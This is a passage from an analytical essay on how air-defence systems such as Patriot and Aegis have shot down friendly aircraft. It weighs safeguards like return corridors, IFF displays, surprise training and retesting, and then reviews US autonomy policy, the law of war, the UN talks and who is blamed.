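A safe return corridor is an agreed route on which crews expect friendly aircraft. The evidence for corridors comes mainly from cases where they were missing or badly planned. The Tornado's return route took no account of the Patriot batteries. In 2024, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg did not know how the Navy's strike jets would return. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the air wing's air-defence briefing for that night had not reached every unit involved and that the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved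 it.

Corridors take planning time as well as fuel, because an enemy may learn a fixed route and planners have to change it. Every change creates a risk that some battery is still using the old route. A damaged jet may also be unable to stay in the corridor.

Moving the authority to fire to a higher headquarters should help if that headquarters knows more than the crew. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force insisted on approving every Patriot shot. Approval often came too slowly for ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", according to Hawley. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

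Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during that phase of the war, but this is weak evidence that the restriction worked. Even at the earlier rate of two shootdowns in about a fortnight, there would have been roughly a one in seven chance of a fortnight without any. No more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction's main risk, that it would weaken the defence against them, was never tested.

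A higher headquarters can also be wrong, as in the F/A-18 case, or slow, as during the Gettysburg incident. Sometimes it can't be reached, which was apparently the situation for the Iranian unit that shot down an airliner without approval in 2020. Holding authority at a higher level works only if the unit can contact that level and the weapon can't fire without permission.

### Second sensors and failed inputs

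A second, independent sensor can be used in two ways, which fail differently. Under a confirmation rule, the battery may fire only if the second sensor also detects a threat. If that sensor breaks down, or a hill hides the missile from it, the battery holds fire and could fail to stop a real attack. Under a veto rule, the battery may fire unless the second sensor shows that the object is friendly. If that sensor breaks down, the rule no longer keeps the battery from firing at a friendly object.

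Identification friend or foe (IFF) can block a shot at a friendly aircraft. Station HYPO, an opinion blog, reports that the Gettysburg's missile system automatically queries a target before any shot and won't fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. No official account confirms this. If the report is right, the safeguard could not protect the jets because the ship's IFF was failing.

The extra sensor must also be independent. The two Patriot batteries that reported the F/A-18 as a missile used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weak evidence that it was one. The Defense Science Board had hopes for MEADS, a planned successor to Patriot, because each battery would have three radars covering every direction and closer links to other systems. These additions would widen the crew's view, but different kinds of sensor would be better at catching a mistake that all the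 radars share.

A display that showed failed inputs could have warned the Gettysburg's new watch that IFF was malfunctioning, by distinguishing "no reply" from "IFF not working". Intermittent faults are harder to display because the computer has to detect them first. It could do so by querying an aircraft already known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, and warning the crew if it gets no reply.

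No public trial shows how much such a display would reduce mistaken shots, and crews can ignore warnings. In *Machine Failing*, Ding reports that the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain ignored fault notices from its navigation system because the displays were hard to interpret. An air-defence crew would also need a procedure for responding to a warning, since it can't stop defending the ship whenever IFF fails.

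### Training with surprises

Training can teach crews what the computer gets wrong and how to check it. Experiments with operators suggest that people with relevant training follow bad advice less often. The Patriot battery held fire on the F/A-18's flight leader, which also suggests that crews can catch the computer's mistakes if they have enough time.

Ding doubts that better crews could have prevented much in 2003, because they had so little time and such poor data. That objection is fair for the last minute before a shot, but a more expert crew might have obtained missing IFF codes or asked for narrower missile criteria hours earlier.

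Crews shouldn't know in advance when a test or exercise will include a surprise. DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*, a 2010 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, found that a Patriot crew had known about a simulated cyberattack beforehand, which biased the results. DOT&E recommended mixing such attacks into ordinary operational tests so that crews wouldn't know when to expect them. Friendly jets that look like missiles should be just as unpredictable. If every exercise includes one, crews will learn to look for it, and if half the missile symbols in training turn out to be jets, crews may hesitate too long over real missiles.

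The larger burden is on people's time. Hawley argues that Patriot operators don't stay in hands-on jobs long enough to become proficient, because routine Army postings move them on. Keeping them in those jobs would require the Army to change how it assigns and promotes soldiers, which buying a new simulator would not. Simulators can't fully solve the problem, because the extreme situations that most need human skill are also the hardest to reproduce.

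### Testing after each change

The strongest argument for retesting the whole system whenever part of the software changes is that the clock fault behind the 1991 Dhahran failure became dangerous after an upgrade. Another is that the Patriot software DOT&E assessed in 2010 performed better than the previous version against some kinds of threat but worse against others, and an army that tested only the improvements would have missed the decline.

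That test included no sustained operations phase, the kind of trial most likely to reveal a fault like the one at Dhahran. DOT&E had approved a reduced test because the software had changed less than expected. The Army had also not carried out earlier recommendations to simulate IFF in its test equipment and to conduct a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target, both of which related to the causes of the Tornado's loss seven years earlier. The Army had satisfied two of ten outstanding recommendations.

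Testing also fails as a safeguard if nobody acts on the results. Hawley describes a limited test in 2006 of an earlier software version, PDB-6. The Army's evaluation centre concluded that operating it demanded more skill than Army training provided. Even so, the request to release the software mostly ignored the human problems and reported that all was well.

Testing delays corrections, and batteries remain exposed to a fault while they wait, as they did at Dhahran. The test in the 2010 assessment ran from November 2009 to July 2010. A sensible compromise would be to release urgent corrections after a short set of standard tests and run the longer trials afterwards, but crews would have to know which tests were still unfinished.

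### Three explanations of why accidents recur

In Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, unexpected interactions cause accidents in systems that are complex and so tightly coupled that a problem spreads before anyone can stop it. Ding's example is a false nuclear alert in 1979, when training data entered American warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure.

The theory also explains why safeguards conflict. Tightly coupled systems need central control because small mistakes spread quickly, while complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand what is happening. Patriot needs both, so giving the crew authority and taking it away carry different risks. Adding a safeguard can also make the system more complex, as commanders found when they put the launchers on standby.

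Research on high-reliability organisations studies people who manage dangerous technology well, usually in settings such as air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks. These organisations look for small failures, learn from them and listen to experienced staff, whatever their rank. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units did not meet this standard, and warned that it is difficult to move towards it. Several high-reliability organisations had to build their own subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations.

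Ding argues that both approaches start too late, after the weapon is in service. In "waterfall" development, officials write detailed requirements, contractors build the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The system went into service with that interface because so much money had already been spent.

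| Explanation | Why accidents recur | Safeguards it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Parts interact in unexpected ways, too fast for anyone to stop | Corridors that keep friendly aircraft clear, simpler modes, more time before a shot |
| High-reliability organisations | Units overlook small failures or ignore people who notice them | Longer training, experienced crews, fault reporting |
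| Late user involvement | Operators find problems after the design is hard to change | Early trials with operators, clearer displays, testing throughout development |

Ding's positive example is a flight-planning program from Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software unit. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the program began to fail as the number of flights exceeded what it could handle. Engineers who were in contact with its users made several corrections within 12 hours.

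This shows the value of direct contact between users and programmers, but it is weak evidence about weapons. The program scheduled aircraft and did not identify targets, and Ding acknowledges that the example covers only one mission. A 12-hour correction to missile software could also make the weapon worse against some other threat, as the 2010 Patriot update did. Users were involved late in all three accidents Ding describes, but without a comparison to similar systems that had no accidents, we can't tell how much late involvement raises the risk.

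### The Army's partial reforms

In Hawley's view, the Army's most important change after 2003 was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and put cases like the 2003 shootdowns into training. Instructors began teaching operators how to query the system about a track's label. But the Army mostly added new material to old courses without making the training substantially longer.

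It also tried out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, in response to the view that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. A larger team can consult more sources, but it may have a minute or less to do so. Extra people do not guarantee a correct decision, since the cruisers Vincennes and Gettysburg both had combat information centres when they shot down the wrong aircraft.

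Simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common in the 2006 test, which included the new software and the coordination centre. DOT&E found in 2010 that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. His account predates the new consoles the Army deployed in 2019.

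All three explanations fit this record. Perrow would expect accidents to continue in a system that remained complex and fast. A high-reliability theorist could argue that the Army never gave its crews enough time to become experts. Ding could argue that the Army was correcting a design it had settled on decades earlier. To distinguish between these explanations, the Army would have to compare long-serving crews with ordinary ones on the same software, and then give similar crews a redesigned system.

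The incidents that occurred when tests went off-script do favour surprise training over more drills. They don't show that training alone would be enough.

### The Navy's retraining

The Navy officially blames the Gettysburg shootdown on training and teamwork, an explanation that resembles the high-reliability view. U.S. Fleet Forces Command quoted Admiral Jim Kilby calling the Navy "a learning organization". Officers told TWZ that the Navy had started 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface warfare tactics. The investigating admiral wanted dozens of units to receive the report so they could change their own practices.

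The Department of War says that centre expects to graduate about 145 tactics instructors in 2026, up from 84 in 2015. More instructors should help, but the comparison starts nine years before the shootdown, so the increase can't all be a response to it.

The Truman strike group's other losses show that high reliability can lapse. Carrier decks are a textbook example of high reliability, yet in May 2025 the Truman lost a jet when a cable meant to stop it on landing failed. Investigators found inadequate maintenance, too few people and insufficient training, and noted the strain of sustained combat. Good habits can evidently weaken when an organisation is overworked, and a training programme won't restore them if ships still lack the time to train together, as those in the Gettysburg's group did.

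The Navy's corrections to the Aegis software fit Ding's explanation better, because sailors had seen IFF fail repeatedly before the Navy learned how widespread the problem was. Retraining could make crews quicker to report such faults, and closer contact with the programmers could speed up the fixes.

Outsiders can't yet tell whether these measures work. Many of the investigation's conclusions are withheld from the published version, and Air Force Times notes that it remains partly unclear how the Navy will prevent similar accidents. The Navy could test the measures by giving both retrained crews and other crews an unannounced exercise in which IFF fails intermittently while friendly jets return during a missile attack. It could then compare how many jets each group fires at and how many missiles each lets through.

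## Rules on human control and who is blamed

Neither US policy nor international law requires a person to approve each shot from a missile battery or a gun. Both call for human judgement over the use of force but do not specify how much or at what stage. After a mistaken shot, investigators often have to decide how much judgement a particular crew should have exercised, and when, already knowing the outcome.

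### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits that description, even though a crew is watching and can stop it.

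Some of the detailed requirements correspond to problems that crews have had in combat. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. In 2003 a Patriot officer apparently ordered launchers to ready without realising that the system would then fire by itself. The display must also show the system's status. In 2024 the watch on the cruiser Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing. The services must also monitor whether changes in the software or operating environment call for new tests.

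The directive fits artillery less well. It doesn't cover unguided munitions, such as ordinary shells, or software that isn't a weapon system. A program such as Maven that proposes a target for a howitzer could therefore fall outside it, although the Pentagon could choose to treat the program and the gun together as one semi-autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

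### The exemption for bases and ships

Developers of an autonomous weapon normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the weapon enters service. The same applies if they add automatic engagement to an older weapon. But the directive exempts weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the weapon and its intended targets are objects, not people. The weapon can be some distance from the base it protects if it is part of a networked defence.

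A Patriot battery guarding an airfield and an Aegis system guarding a cruiser both appear to qualify for the exemption from senior review. The exemption covers only that review, so testing, training and legal review are still required. Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt.

The exemption has a sensible reason: waiting for approval is most dangerous when a base is under missile attack. These weapons have also been tested and used for decades. But the exemption covers the systems with the longest public record of shooting at the wrong aircraft. Restricting the targets to objects gives little protection, because a jet that the computer has labelled as a missile looks like a permitted target.

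The Pentagon can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. Outside experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the review procedure clearer but added no major new limits.

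### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

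Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, worried that a hurried rewrite would weaken the safeguards. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including cases that result from targeting recommendations. That question applies to autonomous weapons and also to programs like Maven, where a person still makes the decision.

Congress may write its own rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. A Senate committee's defence bill would make the phrase somewhat more specific. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the system record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and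 in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass. The Senate bill relies on DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to check that the weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Verifying targets under the law of war

The law of war applies whichever mode a weapon is in. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

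"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the law requires less of a Patriot crew with a minute to decide than of a staff with a week. Software can raise the standard, because a commander can hardly argue that a check was impracticable if a program can compare every target with a list of schools in a few seconds. But a headquarters that aims for 1,000 decisions an hour creates much of its own time pressure, and the law doesn't specify how far it may do so.

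What the rules tell people to assume about a target also matters. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was following regional directives to presume that every aircraft leaving Iran was hostile.

These duties exist mainly to protect civilians. They give friendly pilots little protection, because militaries usually handle accidental killings of their own forces through rules of engagement and discipline.

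### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026, its review conference in Geneva ended without agreement to negotiate binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and will decide later whether to make it binding.

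Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Because the convention works by consensus, either country could block the proposal.

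*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, it committed them only to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the mandate that JURIST reports is consistent with this account.

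The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see it as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

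A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover many air defence failures. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines these weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. People ordered the shots at Iran Air Flight 655, the British Tornado and the jets that the Gettysburg fired on. The shot at the F/A-18 is the clearest exception, if Hawley's account is right.

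The United States and China, the two leading military powers, may also have agreed between themselves that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this agreement after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. No written statement released after the talks included it, whereas in November 2024 the White House stated in writing that President Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreement is best treated as one official's description of a conversation. His description also leaves unclear whether "involved" means choosing the target, merely being present, or something in between.

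### A warm body at the console

Military officials often use the phrase "positive human control" to reassure people about automated weapons, but this requirement has the same weakness. Hawley says that forces have met it with little more than a "warm body" at the console. An operator could satisfy it without having learned how the system fails and without a second source of information.

All four of the best-documented American shootdowns satisfied it too, since trained people were on duty each time. Stricter definitions separate the cases better.

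| Shootdown | Did a person knowingly order the shot? | Could that person check the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | Yes: the correct altitude was on a nearby display |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Barely: the crew had only an IFF query and a slow radio relay |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably not, if Hawley is right | In principle, but the missiles launched first |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes | Partly: IFF was failing, but other people had better information |

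A rule that a person must knowingly order each shot would have prevented, at most, the loss of the F/A-18. A rule that the person must have a working way to check the target would have addressed more of the cases, but it is much harder to write because it would have to specify which evidence is enough, how many seconds the operator needs, and what the crew should do if the second source fails during an attack. Governments can agree on "human control" partly because the phrase doesn't specify these details.

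### How practice can lower the standard

Bode and Watts argue that militaries have been answering these questions through practice, without public debate. They examined 28 air-defence systems with automated functions, from several countries. Militaries added these functions in steps, each of which seemed a reasonable response to a faster threat. As they did, operators moved from selecting targets to supervising a machine that selected them, often with less understanding of how it chose and only seconds to object.

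Governments also came to treat these systems as ordinary and acceptable. In discussions of future weapons, they could cite air defence as proof that people remain in control. Bode and Watts argue that repeated practice like this creates a norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate, even though nobody negotiated it. A treaty that used existing air defences as its model of acceptable control would make a low standard permanent.

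Patriot's history supports much of this. Hawley found that its crews became supervisors "by degrees", and Directive 3000.09 now exempts such defences from its most demanding review. But human control hasn't declined steadily. In the 1970s, Safeguard crews had less to decide during a battle than Patriot crews did in semi-automatic mode. Practice can also raise the standard. The US Air Force moved the decision to fire from Patriot crews to a higher headquarters, but only after the 2003 shootdowns had killed three people.

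It's also difficult to show that practice causes the norm. Governments may accept automatic air defence because they think they have no other way to stop missiles, and would do so even without the example of earlier systems. Researchers could test this by looking at weapons whose operators have plenty of time to decide. If militaries reduced human control there too, and cited air defence as a precedent, Bode and Watts would have stronger evidence.

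### Control before the battle

Many governments reply that people exercise most of their control before the last few seconds before a weapon fires. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that what matters is whether a weapon carries out the intentions of its commanders and operators. People can ensure this when they design and test the weapon, decide where it may operate, and choose what it may attack.

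The ICRC accepts part of this. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the type of target and the area, duration and situations of use. In August 2026 it published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

The Tornado's loss shows how much decisions made before an engagement can matter. The crew that shot it down had a minute to decide and hardly any evidence, while the people who set the computer's criteria for identifying missiles had months. Narrower criteria would probably have done more to prevent the loss than a more alert operator.

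However, earlier control works only for situations that someone has foreseen. Patriot's designers, testers and commanders all had a chance to address known misclassifications before 2003, but each group left them for the crew to catch. Spreading control over many people can also leave nobody accountable for the result. The reply is therefore convincing only if somebody is responsible for each early decision and can change it when circumstances change, for example when friendly aircraft start to outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one.

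### Who takes the blame

When an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the missiles that hit the F/A-18, Hawley accused it of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The signs that the target was a friendly jet stood out to the board because it already knew what the target was, but the director saw them among many other signs, seconds after an unintended launch.

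An inquiry could test for hindsight bias by showing other qualified officers the same screens at the same speed, mixed with screens from real missile attacks, without telling them how the case ended. If most of them also allowed the launch, a reprimand would punish the director for an ordinary response. The law of war also guards against hindsight bias by judging commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

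Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains more broadly why people like the director are blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system may similarly take the blame, despite having had little control over the system, and so protect the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame still went to the operators.

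The Navy replaced the Gettysburg's captain, and its short public summary left out the fleet-wide IFF fault. Elish's idea describes that summary well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the captain was treated unfairly. A captain has far more control than an operator, and investigators found that this one could have allowed for the ship's weaknesses. They also found that the decision to fire was unreasonable even given the information available.

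The operator does not always take the blame, and sometimes nobody does. The US military disciplined nobody for shooting down the Tornado, and it withdrew the one letter of censure over Flight 655. In contrast, an Iranian court in 2023 sentenced the commander of the missile unit that shot down Flight 752 to 13 years in prison, and nine other people to between one and three years. The heaviest penalty went to the person closest to the launch, though that person had apparently fired without the required approval.

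Manufacturers rarely face trial. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected claims by families of Flight 655's victims against the government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. The court reasoned that in combat neither owes a duty of care to people the military targets, even if it targets them by mistake. Because there was no trial, the displays were not examined in public.

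### The case for holding commanders responsible

Commanders control much of what makes a mistake more or less likely. They choose the operating mode, set the watch rota, and decide whether to keep operating with faulty equipment. They can also demand repairs or training from people who would ignore a petty officer. If software faults excused commanders, they would have less reason to ask what was broken, and a shootdown with many causes could end with nobody held responsible. The US Navy goes furthest in holding commanders responsible. Its regulations make a captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute", and it can remove a captain it has lost confidence in without proving a personal fault.

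The same argument applies to people higher up. The Gettysburg's captain didn't cut the strike group's training from ten days to two, or approve the Aegis software for the whole fleet. If responsibility follows the power to prevent the accident, the people who made those decisions should answer for them too, including officials who accept a weapon after its tests have revealed a problem. Trump's June memorandum doesn't clearly help to assign this responsibility. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum's line about commanders being "personally accountable" covers censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, and does not mention mistaken attacks.

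Crews' behaviour also depends on what their leaders count as a failure. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the defence secretary had told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The order concerns approvals rather than individual shots, and slow approvals can leave a base undefended. But if a commander's record lists only delays caused by caution, the commander has a reason to approve requests that need closer review.

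Punishment can also discourage people from reporting faults. A sailor who expects trouble for reporting that IFF failed on the last watch may keep quiet, and the next watch will trust it. The US armed forces deal with this after aircraft accidents by holding two inquiries. One looks for causes and promises witnesses that their statements won't be used to discipline them, while the other collects its own evidence and can lead to punishment. The Senate bill's collection of near misses would work better with the same promise, because in most near misses only the crew know anything went wrong.
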